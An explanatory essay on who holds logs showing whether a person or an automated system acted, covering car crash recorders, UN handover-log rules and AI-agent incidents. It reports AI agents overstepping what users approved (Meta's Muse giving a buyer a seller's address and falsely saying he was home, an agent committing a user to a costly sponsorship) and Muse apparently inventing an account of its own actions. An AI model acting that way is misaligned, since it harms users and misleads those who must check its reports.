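# Who holds the evidence about whether a human or an AI took an action

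## Shared control and the records that show who acted

Some cars now steer themselves part of the time, and some software answers messages or buys things on its user's behalf. When something goes wrong, either the person or the automated system could have caused it. The best evidence of which one did is usually a log, and the company that built the system usually holds it.

In August 2025 Justine Saint Amour's Tesla Cybertruck hit a concrete barrier on a Houston overpass. According to Gizmodo, her lawsuit alleges that the car failed to follow a bend while its driver-assistance system was on, and that she switched the system off and tried to regain control too late. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on X that the company's logs showed she had switched the system off four seconds before the crash.

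Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day in September 2026. Muse is an AI agent, an AI system that uses tools such as a browser or a messaging account to carry out tasks in several steps. According to *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026), Robb says Muse agreed to a lowball price for his keyboard, gave the buyer his home address and told the buyer he was home when he wasn't. A Meta executive replied that in earlier reports of this kind, Muse had been following direct instructions.

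### Three forms of mixed control

Both disputes arise from mixed control, in which a person and an automated system can each cause the same action, in turn or at the same time.

The simplest form of shared control is taking turns. The driver switches the system on, the system drives, and then the driver takes over again. At most moments only one of them is driving, so the engagement status (whether the automated function was on, off or overridden) usually shows who was in control. But "on" and "off" don't describe the transitions well. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a driving-simulator experiment that compared taking turns with steering together through a shared wheel. Once the driver's force on the wheel had stayed below a threshold for more than a second, the automation's force rose gradually until it had full authority again or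 the driver intervened.

Control can also happen at the same time. A driver presses the accelerator while the system steers, or pushes against a wheel that the system is turning. *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* (2017) treats the steering case as a weighted sum:

steering = (driver's weight × driver's input) + (system's weight × system's input)

The weights are the authority each side has, and the paper's method changes them automatically as the driver's apparent intention changes. Suppose the driver steers 10 degrees left, the system steers straight ahead, and the driver's weight is 0.3. The car steers 3 degrees left, just as it would for a driver who had full authority and steered 3 degrees left. A log of wheel angles alone therefore doesn't show whether the driver was opposing the system or steering gently. That difference could matter a good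 deal after a crash, because in the paper's simulations the driver needed more effort to avoid an obstacle when the automation had more authority.

In delegation, a person sets a goal and the system picks the steps (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*). In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman had started the process but had chosen none of the messages. He said he could not pay, and ended up spending nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

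### Causing, authorising and being liable

Arguments about such cases tend to conflate three questions: who or what physically caused the action (whose foot or keystroke, or which program, issued the command), who authorised it, and who is legally liable for it. A log can show who or what caused the action and sometimes helps establish who authorised it, but it never determines who is liable.

In the Cybertruck case, both sides accept that the driver, Saint Amour, disengaged the system before impact. Her lawyer, Bob Hilliard, says she did so because the system was already failing, and that by then it was too late to correct the car's path, according to Electrek's *Tesla says FSD was off before Cybertruck crash*. Electrek, a persistent critic of Tesla's system, agrees with Hilliard and cites research that drivers need five to eight seconds to re-engage mentally. A fuller log might show how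 fast the car was going and whether the system had begun to turn, but it would not settle what a carmaker owes a driver it tells to supervise, which the court has to decide.

Robb's dispute was mostly about authorisation. Sood (2026) noted in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was initially unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on authorisation it already had. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb had given Muse his building's address as a pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. He thought Muse would still ask before accepting an offer or arranging a visit, but it didn't have to, because the standing permission covered a reply template with the address in it. Meta's review found "no breach of privacy controls", which may well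 be right, but that finding doesn't settle whether Robb had agreed to a stranger turning up at his building.

A logged approval often doesn't show that the user considered the specific action. Meta executives told Axios, in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), that people who must approve every small action may start approving reflexively, so Muse lets lower-risk tasks proceed on an earlier authorisation. Constant prompts fill the log with approvals nobody thought about, while a standing permission leaves one approval given before the user knew what would result. Google's records of agents' purchases can show what information each party received, but according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), they don't help when the agent buys something its user never approved.

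Yao tries to get more out of the log by asking four things about the specific step that did the harm:

- Does the log contain a goal that a human set?
- Does a chain of logged subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
- Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible or legally consequential one, without asking for confirmation?

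These questions help a court work out what the user authorised the agent to do. In the Davos case, the answers would probably show that the sponsorship served Heyneman's goal by a means he never approved. A court would still have to decide who pays. On Yao's account, the developer may be liable if it let the agent negotiate without spending caps or confirmation steps, and a user who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to make contracts may share the fault. That rule is a choice, and others are possible. Yao notes that a California law, AB 316, already stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence, so proof that the agent acted alone does not end the case.

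### What a useful record contains

To show who physically caused an action, a record needs the command, its source, the time, the engagement status and any override by the person. Here is an invented log of an account that a user and an agent share:

| Time | Command | Source | Agent status | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:02:10 | Reply "still for sale" | agent | on | no |
| 18:20:45 | Accept offer of $40 | user | on | no |
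| 18:21:03 | Send pickup address | agent | on | no |
| 19:27:31 | Reply "I'm here" | agent | on | no |
| 19:44:12 | Cancel sale | user | paused | yes |

The user took the offer, and eighteen seconds later the agent sent out the address. Now delete the "source" column. The last line is still clear enough, since only the user can override the agent. Each of the other four could have come from either of them, which leaves sixteen possible histories. In one of them the user did everything; in another the agent accepted $40 without asking anybody. The status column doesn't help, because the agent was on the whole time and the user could go on typing in the same app. (In a car where driver and system strictly take turns, losing the field would do less harm, because the status nearly implies the source.)

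A log may lack a field for whether a human or an AI acted because current logging practice assumes an identifiable human behind every online action. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) reports this assumption from a workshop of lawyers, technologists and former officials. Under it, the account name is enough to identify who acted. Some services have started to adapt. GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, now has event fields for whether the actor is an AI agent and which agent session produced the event, according to *Where Accountability Lives* (2026). The documentation for Git, the underlying tool for tracking changes to code, still defines no standard label for an agent's authorship.

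A correct source field can also be incomplete. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that passes a task to a second agent, which uses an outside add-on to fetch sensitive data. The log shows the second agent's request but not the agent that delegated the task. For delegated work, the source field has to include both the program that issued the command and the chain of instructions that led to it.

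Someone has to interpret even an intact chain. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the personal agent OpenClaw, sorts an agent's actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it started itself, and those nobody can classify. It adds that a language model's decisions vary from run to run, so a complete set of inputs does not guarantee a single explanation of what the agent did. An investigator can use a log to establish that the agent sent the address, but it is harder to determine why.

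### Who can see the record

Evidential asymmetry means that one side of a dispute holds the records that would settle it, or is the only side that can read them. In disputes over mixed control, that side is usually the developer, the company that builds and runs the automated system. The developer has four advantages, and removing one may leave the others.

To begin with, the developer decides what the system records. A court can order a company to hand over a file, but not a field that its engineers never created. (Cars' crash recorders, which cover only a few seconds around a crash, are partly an exception, since regulators have a say in them.)

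The developer also stores the record. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse runs on a dedicated cloud computer. According to Techlicious, Meta says it keeps a full audit trail of what the agent did.

A company that stores a log could still open it to everyone affected, but it tends to choose which parts to release and when. Musk described the Cybertruck log in a single sentence on X, and Teslarati's *Elon Musk clarifies viral Tesla Cybertruck accident with driver logs* notes that Tesla's logs have helped shift responsibility away from the company before. Musk's sentence seems to have been accurate, since the driver's own lawyer accepts the point. But a company that can choose when to publish can also keep quiet about an unfavourable log, and outsiders can't tell how often that happens.

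Lastly, the developer may be the only one who can interpret the format. GitHub's event records, for example, have a field for whether the actor is a bot, but the documentation that *Where Accountability Lives* examined does not define it, so a reader cannot tell what GitHub counts as a bot. If a court ordered a developer to hand over a whole file of such fields, the developer would no longer control access to the records, but the people who received them would still understand little of what they recorded.

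Muse's controls let users review the agent's actions, according to EconoTimes. But Robb says he learned what his permission covered after going through the activity with Meta, the company he was complaining about.

### Why memory is a weak substitute

A user without the record has to rely on memory, and events in a car may move too fast to remember clearly. Condon (2026) reports in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* that the driver in a fatal 2026 crash in Texas told police the self-driving software was on, but federal investigators concluded that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator. He may not have been lying, since someone can remember switching a system on without clearly remembering what their foot did next.

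A user who delegates a task may have nothing to remember. Robb says Muse told him about the sale late in the evening, after the buyer had left. A user who does remember something has an obvious interest in the outcome, so the other side has a reason to doubt their account.

Asking the agent what it did is not much better. In another dispute that September, the columnist Jason Aten reported that Muse had read private messages without permission, and Meta denied it. In *Muse privacy and trust*, the developer Manton Reece (2026) reported that he had written test code for his own Mac and found that the operating system blocked such access unless the user had granted it. He sided with Meta, but he also concluded that Muse had made up its first explanation of what it had done, and that it was "really hard to go back in time" and find out what went wrong. His test is useful evidence of what the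 software could do but, unlike a record, it cannot show which permissions were in place on Aten's computer that day.

### Why developers keep the records themselves

Developers have legitimate reasons to store logs centrally. One is safety analysis, because someone with all the logs can spot a fault that appears in one car in ten thousand, which each owner would see as bad luck. For agents, central logs have a more immediate use. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that a company that can match a harmful action to a session and an account can investigate, warn the person running the agent, shut it down, preserve evidence and respond to valid legal demands.

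Security is also a concern, because the user, or an attacker who has taken over the agent, can alter a log kept only on the user's device. Companies also have privacy duties, often towards people other than their customer. The history of Robb's sale, for example, includes the buyer's messages. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026), which traces agents' actions back through their histories, recommends access controls and data minimisation for real histories of this kind. A detailed log may also reveal trade secrets, such as the hidden instructions a company gives its model or the way a car's software weighs what its sensors detect.

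These are good reasons to keep a central copy and to be careful about who sees all of it, but weaker reasons to keep the only copy. A competitor would learn very little from a table like the one above, with its five short columns, and the person asking for it is often the one whose privacy the company has a duty to protect.

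## What a car's crash recorder captures and who owns the data

Nearly every new car in the United States has an event data recorder (EDR), a function that stores a few seconds of technical data around a crash. It often runs on the computer that fires the air bags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, sets the minimum contents of the EDR's record in 49 CFR Part 563.

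Part 563 applies only to cars that have a recorder, and it doesn't require carmakers to install one. Still, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021 had a recorder that met the standard. The rule also covers only vehicles that weigh 5,500 pounds or less unloaded, and one member of the public warned the agency that some newer electric vehicles exceed that limit. Tesla's Cybertruck, the vehicle in Saint Amour's lawsuit, weighs more than 6,000 pounds, so it seems to be exempt.

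### How a recording starts

While the car is running, the recorder keeps overwriting a short stretch of data in temporary memory. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2023), the text of Part 563 before its latest amendments, requires the recorder to save that data if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds, or if an air bag or similar restraint fires.

That threshold works for collisions with walls and other cars, but pedestrians are much lighter. If a 1,800 kg car at 50 km/h hits a 75 kg person and carries them along, the impact slows the car by only about 2 km/h, a quarter of the threshold. A car could therefore kill someone while its assistance system was driving and leave no crash recording. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety suggested that automatic emergency braking should also trigger a recording, but NHTSA replied that this fell outside the scope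 of its 2024 rule.

### What the recorder stores

Part 563 has a list of 15 data elements that every recorder must store. A longer list covers elements that are mostly optional, but that must follow a standard format if the carmaker records them. These are the ones that matter most here:

| Data | Required? | What the recorder stores |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | yes | the speed the car's own sensors indicate |
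| Accelerator | yes | how far the driver is pressing the pedal, in percent |
| Brake | yes | whether the driver is pressing the pedal, on or off |
| Driver's seat belt | yes | fastened or not, one second before the crash |
| Crash severity | yes | change in speed, 100 times a second during the impact |
| Air bags | yes | when each front air bag fired |
| Steering | optional | the angle of the steering wheel |
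| Anti-lock brakes | optional | active or not |
| Stability control | optional | on, off or engaged |

The recorder stores no sound or video under this definition, and no names or locations.

If an air bag fires, the recorder must lock the memory so that nothing can overwrite the recording. For crashes in which no air bag fires, the carmaker can choose whether a full recorder overwrites the recording with a new event or leaves the new event unrecorded. A driver who keeps driving after a minor collision could lose the recording of it if another collision follows.

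The recorder also has to survive the crash. A capacitor supplies enough power to finish writing the data if the battery fails, and the data must stay readable for at least 10 days after the government's standard front and side crash tests. NHTSA exempts the accelerator, brake and engine-speed data from this requirement, probably because laboratories usually tow test cars into the barrier with the engine off. The tests therefore don't check the pedal data, which matter most in an argument about who was driving, but they should survive because they are normally stored in the same memory as everything else.

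Carmakers must ensure that a tool for reading the required data is on sale within 90 days of a model's first sale. An investigator with the tool, access to the car and legal permission can then copy the data without the carmaker's help, which removes much of the developer's usual advantage. Part 563 also sets the units and accuracy of the data (speed to within 1 km/h, for example), so the investigator can understand it.

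### From 5 seconds to 20

For years the rule required only 5 seconds of data before a crash, at 2 samples a second. In 2015 Congress told NHTSA to find out how much data investigators need, and the agency commissioned a study from Virginia Tech.

The researchers examined recordings from real crashes to find when the driver first reacted. According to NHTSA, the recordings began too late to show the driver's first steering movement in 88% of crashes in which the car left the road, 80% of rear-end collisions and 64% of collisions at intersections. The researchers couldn't tell from those recordings how much longer they needed to be, so they turned to studies that had tracked ordinary drivers continuously. They concluded that 20 seconds of recording would cover the driver's actions in 90% of cases, or 12.3 seconds if intersections were excluded.

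In December 2024 NHTSA changed the recording standard for crash recorders to 20 seconds at 10 samples a second. The change applies to data on speed, accelerator and brake, and to data on steering, engine speed, anti-lock brakes and stability control if the carmaker chooses to record it.

A car travelling at a steady 62 mph (about 100 km/h) covers 27.7 metres every second, which gives the following:

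| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the crash | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Distance covered | 139 m | 554 m |
| Time between samples | 0.5 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Distance between samples | 13.9 m | 2.8 m |
| Samples of each element | 11 | 201 |

At the old recording rate, a driver could push the accelerator to the floor for a quarter of a second, travelling 7 metres, without the data showing it.

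The longer window may matter even more in disputes over mixed control. Suppose a driver switches off the assistance system four seconds before impact, as Musk said Saint Amour did. A recorder built to the old rule has two samples from before she switched it off, at 5 and 4.5 seconds before impact. One built to the new rule has 160, covering 16 seconds. Her lawyer claims the system was already failing when she took over, and two samples would do little to test that.

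Neither version gives exact times. A sample labelled "one second before the crash" can come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the crash itself, and at 62 mph the car covers about 30 metres in that time. The 2024 rule kept this tolerance. The recorded elements aren't synchronised with each other either, so an investigator can't always tell whether the driver braked just before or just after the car began to turn. More frequent samples reduce this problem but don't remove it.

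### Why the longer recording arrives so late

Three industry organizations petitioned NHTSA to reconsider. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2025), a proposal responding to the petitions, describes their differing objections. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, argued that the agency had shown too little safety benefit and underestimated the work involved. The recorder committee of SAE International, an engineering society, said that 20-second recordings would capture speculative actions unrelated to the crash, and that recorders should help reconstruct crashes rather than monitor drivers. FCA, the US arm of the carmaker Stellantis, supported longer recordings but wanted more time to implement them.

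The cost of the upgrade is disputed and hard to judge from outside. NHTSA estimated $0.87 to $2.20 per car. The extra data for all seven elements total 1,330 bytes per crash, about as much as a long paragraph of text. The Alliance estimated $5.40 per car, plus $8.4 million per manufacturer for development and testing. It also noted that NHTSA's figures for the backup capacitors were off by a factor of about a thousand. NHTSA admitted using the wrong unit but found that the price difference was still two cents.

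The agency kept the 20 seconds and gave the industry more time. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), the final rule published in May, replaces the original deadline of September 2027 with a gradual schedule. It applies to the cars that each manufacturer builds with a recorder:

| Built from | Share that must meet the new rule |
|---|---|
| September 2028 | 25% |
| September 2029 | 50% |
| September 2030 | 75% |
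| September 2031 | 100% |

Small manufacturers have until September 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until September 2033.

NHTSA's main reason was that carmakers could make the change when they redesign a model, instead of halfway through its production. It estimated the savings at $35.5 million to $89.8 million. It also feared that some manufacturers would switch off their recorders rather than meet the earlier date, which they can legally do because the recorder is voluntary. The agency had heard the same warning before the 2024 rule, but said then that it did not share the concern.

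Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, opposed the delay, arguing that the update needed little more than software changes and a small amount of memory. That seems too optimistic, since even a recorder with enough memory needs testing to make sure it doesn't interfere with the air bags. But four extra years is a long time for a change that the agency estimates will cost about two dollars a car. Some cars built in the summer of 2031 will still keep only five seconds of data, and many of them will be on the road into the 2040s.

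### Does the recorder have to show that driver assistance was on?

Neither list in Part 563 includes a field for whether systems that steer or control speed for the driver were engaged. The closest is an optional field that records whether stability control, a different function, was on, off or engaged. An investigator would want the same kind of field for those driving systems.

NHTSA has had several chances to add such a field. Many commenters asked for one before the 2024 rule. NHTSA agreed that more data might help but said Congress had asked only about the length of recordings. In 2025 NHTSA confirmed that its rules don't require recorders to capture the status of active safety systems. It let manufacturers decide whether to record data from systems that steer and control speed under the driver's supervision. A group from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers then asked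 NHTSA to adopt a standard for handover logs, which record whether a human or a machine was driving. NHTSA declined in 2026 and said it would continue to treat the logs as separate from crash recorders.

Some manufacturers record more than they have to. *NHTSA Crash Investigation Sampling System Event Data Recorder Data Element Benchmarking Study* (Firey, 2025) compared recorders from 15 manufacturers in 18 models, all from model years 2022 to 2024. Eight manufacturers stored the status of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, and seven stored the status of automatic emergency braking. The number of elements beyond Part 563 ranged from 9 for Tesla and Volkswagen to 405 for General Motors. The study covered only one model from most manufacturers, so their other cars may differ. A company whose recorder stores few extra elements may still collect a lot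 of data elsewhere in the car.

None of the recorders stored whether a braking request came from the driver or the vehicle. SAE's recommended practice includes that element, which is the closest thing in a car to the "source" column in the invented account log above. Cruise-control status helps, but it shows only that a system could have been controlling the speed. It doesn't identify the source of a particular command or cover steering.

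The reading tool only has to retrieve the data that Part 563 requires, so a carmaker could store voluntary data, such as cruise control status, without making it readable to anyone else. The longer recording period also needs more memory. The Alliance warned before the 2024 rule that some manufacturers might stop recording driver-assistance status to make room, and NHTSA accepted that they might need to reallocate memory from voluntary data. A carmaker could then record the required 20 seconds of pedal data but less information about whether the driver or the system was in control. Carmakers have extra time to upgrade their hardware, which should make this less likely.

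In Europe, UN Regulation 160 makes the recorder compulsory for new types of cars and vans from July 2022 and for all new ones from July 2024. It keeps the older minimum of 5 seconds at 2 samples a second, but a revised version in force since July 2024 adds data on newer safety technology. According to Firey, the UN list includes the status of adaptive cruise control, emergency braking and several kinds of automated steering. None of the American recorders in the study stored the steering items, though the UN formalised its additions only in 2023, probably too late for most of those models. A European recorder may therefore give better evidence of whether a system was steering, but it has to cover only a quarter of the time that the new American rule requires.

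### What the pedals and the steering wheel can show

Without the engagement status, an investigator has to work out who gave a command from the pedals, the steering wheel and the car's movement.

The accelerator reading is the most useful of these. NHTSA defines it as the acceleration the driver requests through the pedal, so it doesn't include cruise-control commands to the engine. If the car speeds up on a flat road while the reading is zero, something other than the driver's foot is probably responsible. A reading of 100% means the driver was almost certainly pressing the pedal, though perhaps mistaking it for the brake.

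Pedal data would have helped in the fatal Texas crash, where the driver's account differed from the investigators' findings. But it would show only that he pressed the accelerator. To call that an override, investigators also need to know that the system was engaged.

The brake field is weaker because it stores only "on" or "off". A car that slows down while the brake reads "off" may be braking automatically, climbing a hill or, if it is electric, recovering energy after the driver lifts off the accelerator. When the field reads "on", the driver may be braking hard or barely touching the pedal. SAE pointed out that a driver might also press it just to cancel cruise control. NHTSA acknowledged this, but replied that for its study it needed to know only whether the driver had done something.

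An investigator can learn very little from steering data about who was steering. The recorder stores the angle of the wheel but not the force that the driver or the motor applied to it, so the investigator can't tell whether the driver was steering gently or struggling against the system. The recorder might not even register the 3-degree turn in the earlier example, because NHTSA gives the current resolution of steering data as 5 degrees.

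### Who owns the recording

Congress dealt with ownership in the Driver Privacy Act, which it passed in 2015 as part of a larger transport law. Under the U.S. Senate's *Driver Privacy Act of 2015* (2015), the bill behind it, any data "retained by" a crash recorder belong to the car's owner or, if the car is leased, to the lessee. Nobody else may access the data unless one of these exceptions applies:

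- A court or an administrative authority authorises it.
- An owner or lessee consents, in writing, electronically or in an audio recording. Agreeing to a subscription that describes how the data will be retrieved and used also counts.
- Federal safety investigators need the data and don't disclose the owner's identity.
- The data help to determine or provide the emergency medical response to a crash.
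- Researchers use the data to study traffic safety and don't disclose the owner's identity.

The Act protects owners and lessees rather than drivers. Someone who crashes a borrowed car or an employer's van has no rights over the recording, even if it's the best evidence that the crash wasn't their fault. The law firm Hirst Applegate notes that the Act requires permission from "an owner", who need not be the person who owned the car when it crashed. An insurer that takes ownership of a wreck after paying the claim might therefore be able to authorise access itself.

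It's less clear whether the Act covers data that have reached the manufacturer's servers. The ownership clause seems not to, since a copy on a server isn't "retained by" the recorder. The access clause is broader and covers data "recorded or transmitted" by the recorder. If the recorder itself sent the file, an owner could reasonably argue that the access restrictions still apply to the copy.

However, much of the data a modern car sends to its manufacturer comes from computers other than the crash recorder, including those that run driver assistance. An owner could argue that such a computer is also a crash recorder, because Part 563 defines one broadly as any "device or function" that records the car's movements around a crash for later retrieval. But the definition excludes video, and the Senate Commerce Committee, in its report on the bill, *Driver Privacy Act of 2015* (2015), expected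 the recorder to be separate from anything that operates an autonomous vehicle. That expectation doesn't bind a court, but it would probably weaken the owner's argument. The Act may therefore offer owners little help with files like the crash data in Benavides v. Tesla, which the car had sent to Tesla's servers.

Even where the Act applies, it mainly restricts other people's access to the data. It sets no procedure for an owner to demand a copy from the manufacturer and no deadline for providing one. The subscription exception could also give the manufacturer access, because an owner who signs up for a car's connected services may also agree to the accompanying data terms.

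## Logs that must show who was in control

A handover log is meant to show whether the person or the system was driving, and whether the system had asked the person to take over. The UN group that works on both crash recorders and handover logs wants the data to help establish the cause of a crash and identify the status of the automated system and the driver (Doherty, 2021, *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*).

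The two devices leave out different things. The UN crash recorder rule, as published on EUR-Lex, excludes the date, the time, the location and any information about the driver. A handover log has the date and time but needn't include speed, pedal positions or steering angles. The log also doesn't depend on a crash, so if a car hits a pedestrian too lightly to trigger its crash recorder, the log will still show when the system was last switched on or off.

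### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) was the first international rule to require such a log. It comes from UNECE, the UN body that writes vehicle standards for much of the world, and covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads with a barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. While the system is on, it does all the driving. The driver can use the car's screen for other things but must stay available to take over.

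The log must have an entry for each of these events:

| Event | What the entry must distinguish |
|---|---|
| System switched on | |
| System switched off | whether the driver used the off control, steered, or pressed the accelerator or brake while holding the wheel |
| Request to take over | planned event, unplanned event, driver unavailable, driver out of the seat or unbuckled, system failure, or the driver braking, accelerating or indicating |
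| Driver's input reduced or suppressed | |
| Emergency manoeuvre | start and end |
| Minimum risk manoeuvre (the car begins to bring itself to a stop) | |
| Collision | a collision the car detected, or a trigger of the crash recorder |
| Severe failure | of the system or of the vehicle |

The log also records lane changes, but it must keep most of those entries only if an emergency, a collision or an aborted lane change follows within 30 seconds.

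The system can't switch on unless the log is working. If the log fails during a journey, the system must prompt the driver to take over. A carmaker therefore has a strong commercial reason to keep the log running, which it doesn't have with an American crash recorder.

The causes of switching off are less clear-cut than the table suggests. If a driver with both hands off the wheel brakes harder than the system, the driver takes over the speed, but the system keeps steering and asks the driver to take over fully. The log records this as a takeover request caused by braking. Reading that entry to mean that the system was still driving would be only half right, because the driver was already controlling the speed.

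The four causes listed in the January 2023 text also leave out one way the driver can switch the system off. Once the system has asked the driver to take over, the driver can switch it off just by taking hold of the wheel and looking at the road, which is probably one of the most natural ways to respond. The list is a minimum, so a carmaker could add a cause of its own.

For mixed control, the log entry on suppressed driver input may be the most valuable. The system may weaken or ignore the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may also delay switching off until the danger has passed. A driver who says "I turned the wheel and nothing happened" could be right, and an investigator would check this entry.

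Each entry has a date and a time to the nearest second, accurate to within one second. If several entries have the same time, the log must show their order. Investigators must also be able to tell which software version was running, since an update between a crash and the investigation could change how the system behaves.

The regulation sets no minimum capacity for the log. When the log is full, new entries replace the oldest. According to a footnote, UN experts were considering 2,500 entries, which they equated with six months of use, or about 14 entries a day. The entries must survive the standard crash tests and remain readable if the car loses its main power supply. Anyone with a right of access under national law can read them through the diagnostic socket that garages use, and the manufacturer has to provide instructions.

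The regulation does little about an individual wrong entry. It requires "adequate protection against manipulation", and the manufacturer has to satisfy an approval authority about the log before selling the car. The authority can withdraw the approval if production cars don't meet the requirements, but that is a remedy for a faulty model. The section on the log gives a driver no way to challenge a single entry, such as a "steering override" recorded when a pothole jerked the wheel.

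### Ten seconds of an invented takeover

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h with the system on, and there are roadworks ahead that weren't on its map.

| Time | What happens | Entry required | Who is driving | Has the system asked the driver to take over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:04:59 | Normal driving | none | system | no |
| 14:05:00 | System detects the roadworks and asks the driver to take over | request, unplanned event | system | yes |
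| 14:05:04 | Warning gets stronger and the seat vibrates | none | system | yes |
| 14:05:06 | Driver puts down a phone and looks up | none | system | yes |
| 14:05:08 | Driver turns the wheel hard enough to override | off, steering override | driver | yes |
| 14:05:09 | Car hits a barrier | collision, crash recorder trigger | driver | yes |

From 14:05:00 to 14:05:08 the system is still driving, although it has issued a takeover request to the driver. The car covers 222 metres in that time. The regulation requires the system to keep driving during this period. Unless there is a severe failure, it can't begin to stop the car itself until at least ten seconds after the request, which here would have been one second after the crash.

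The carmaker could use this log to argue that the driver ignored a warning for eight seconds, and the driver could use it to argue that the system drove to within 28 metres of a barrier and then left a human to deal with it. The log also doesn't have to record the stronger warning at 14:05:04, so it can't show whether the seat vibrated.

The legal effect of those eight seconds depends on the country. German law requires the driver to take over without undue delay once the system signals them to, or once it is obvious that the system can no longer handle the driving. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 generally protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives until a set transition period has ended. The same log entries could therefore support a case against a driver in Germany but clear one in Great Britain, though the British rules aren't fully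 in force.

Times accurate to within a second are also rather coarse for a dispute about one second. If each time can be off by a second in either direction, the driver may have had control for zero to three seconds before the impact. The four seconds that Musk reported in the Cybertruck case would become two to six. The real error is probably smaller, because the same clock produces both times.

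The crash recorder can narrow this down. If the car has one that meets the UN rule, an investigator must be able to read the log entries from the last 30 seconds before the crash alongside the crash data. If the log has no entries from those 30 seconds, the investigator gets at least the last entry showing the system turning on or off during that trip. Where national privacy law requires it, the car replaces the date and time with the number of seconds before the crash, which is enough for most investigators. The steering angles would then show how the car was steered after 14:05:08, and the log would show that the driver was steering.

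### The newer UN rules

Regulation 157 covers only one kind of system. In June 2025 the UN's vehicle standards forum endorsed guidance on handover logs for automated driving in general, according to *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The guidance is a non-binding reference for people who write regulations. A version summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* recommends keeping a list of time-stamped events, much as in Regulation 157, and a continuous recording of the car's movements and sensor information around events such as collisions.

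The second kind makes the log more like a crash recorder. This is useful because a list of events can show that the system was driving when the car hit a cyclist, but not whether the system detected the cyclist. Chen and Hynd (2025) asked collision investigators which data they couldn't do without, then used invented incidents to show why each item was needed. Their report for the UK transport department, *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, fed into the UN discussions.

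The forum adopted a binding regulation on 24 June 2026 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The final version, UN Regulation 185, included late changes to the data-recording specifications (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The regulation covers automated driving systems in cars, vans, buses and lorries and, unlike Regulation 157, is not restricted to lane keeping. CLEPA, which represents Europe's car-parts suppliers, expected it to take effect in late 2026 or early 2027 (*Shaping the standard*, 2026).

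Camera images are the biggest addition under discussion. In April 2026 the working group on recorders agreed that they should be mandatory from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which describes a proposed correction to the draft. Images would settle many arguments that can't be settled from a list of events, such as whether the barrier in the invented case was visible from 200 metres away. They also take up far more space and show people who never agreed to appear in them. CLEPA warned that excessive data requirements would raise cloud storage costs and complicate vehicle design. That concern is fair for continuous recordings but hardly applies to the handover entries, which are tiny.

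A working paper for the guidance on the new regulation would make those entries easier to reach. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a public standard would govern how people read the data, and the car's display would show when the system went on and off, with limits on who sees the exact times. A driver could then check the most important fact in a dispute without a special tool or the carmaker's help. But the paper also allows the data to be stored off the vehicle, which could return control of the full record to the carmaker.

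The forum adopted a parallel "global technical regulation" for countries that don't use the UN's approval system, including the United States. It has no effect in a country until that country adopts it. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a government can adopt all or part of it, or give written notice that it won't. NHTSA declined to add handover logs to its crash recorder rule, so the regulation may be the most likely way for them to become compulsory in American cars.

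### Why supervised systems fell outside the log

Most cars that steer themselves today, including Teslas like Saint Amour's, have systems that the driver must supervise. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers these systems and requires no handover log. Under the regulation, the system assists the driver but never replaces them, so there is no handover of responsibility for control to record.

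At a UN meeting in September 2023, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD* (2023), the UN's telecommunications agency said that supervised driving systems would also need logs showing who was in control, and China raised the same issue. The carmakers' international association replied that the log was for automated driving only. The co-chair of the recorder group agreed but offered to advise on supervised systems too.

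The exclusion rests on a confusion between legal responsibility and physical cause. Regulation 171 settles who is responsible for supervising, but a court may still need to know whether the driver or the system turned the wheel. A driver accused of swerving would want to show that the system did it, and someone who sues a carmaker over a defect has to show that the system was on. If anything, a log matters more when the driver is legally responsible for whatever the system does.

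Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to notify the approval authority of any crash they learn of that fired an air bag or left someone needing medical treatment, if the system was on at the time or had been on in the previous five seconds. To comply, a manufacturer has to know whether the system was on, but the regulation gives the driver no right to a copy of the report.

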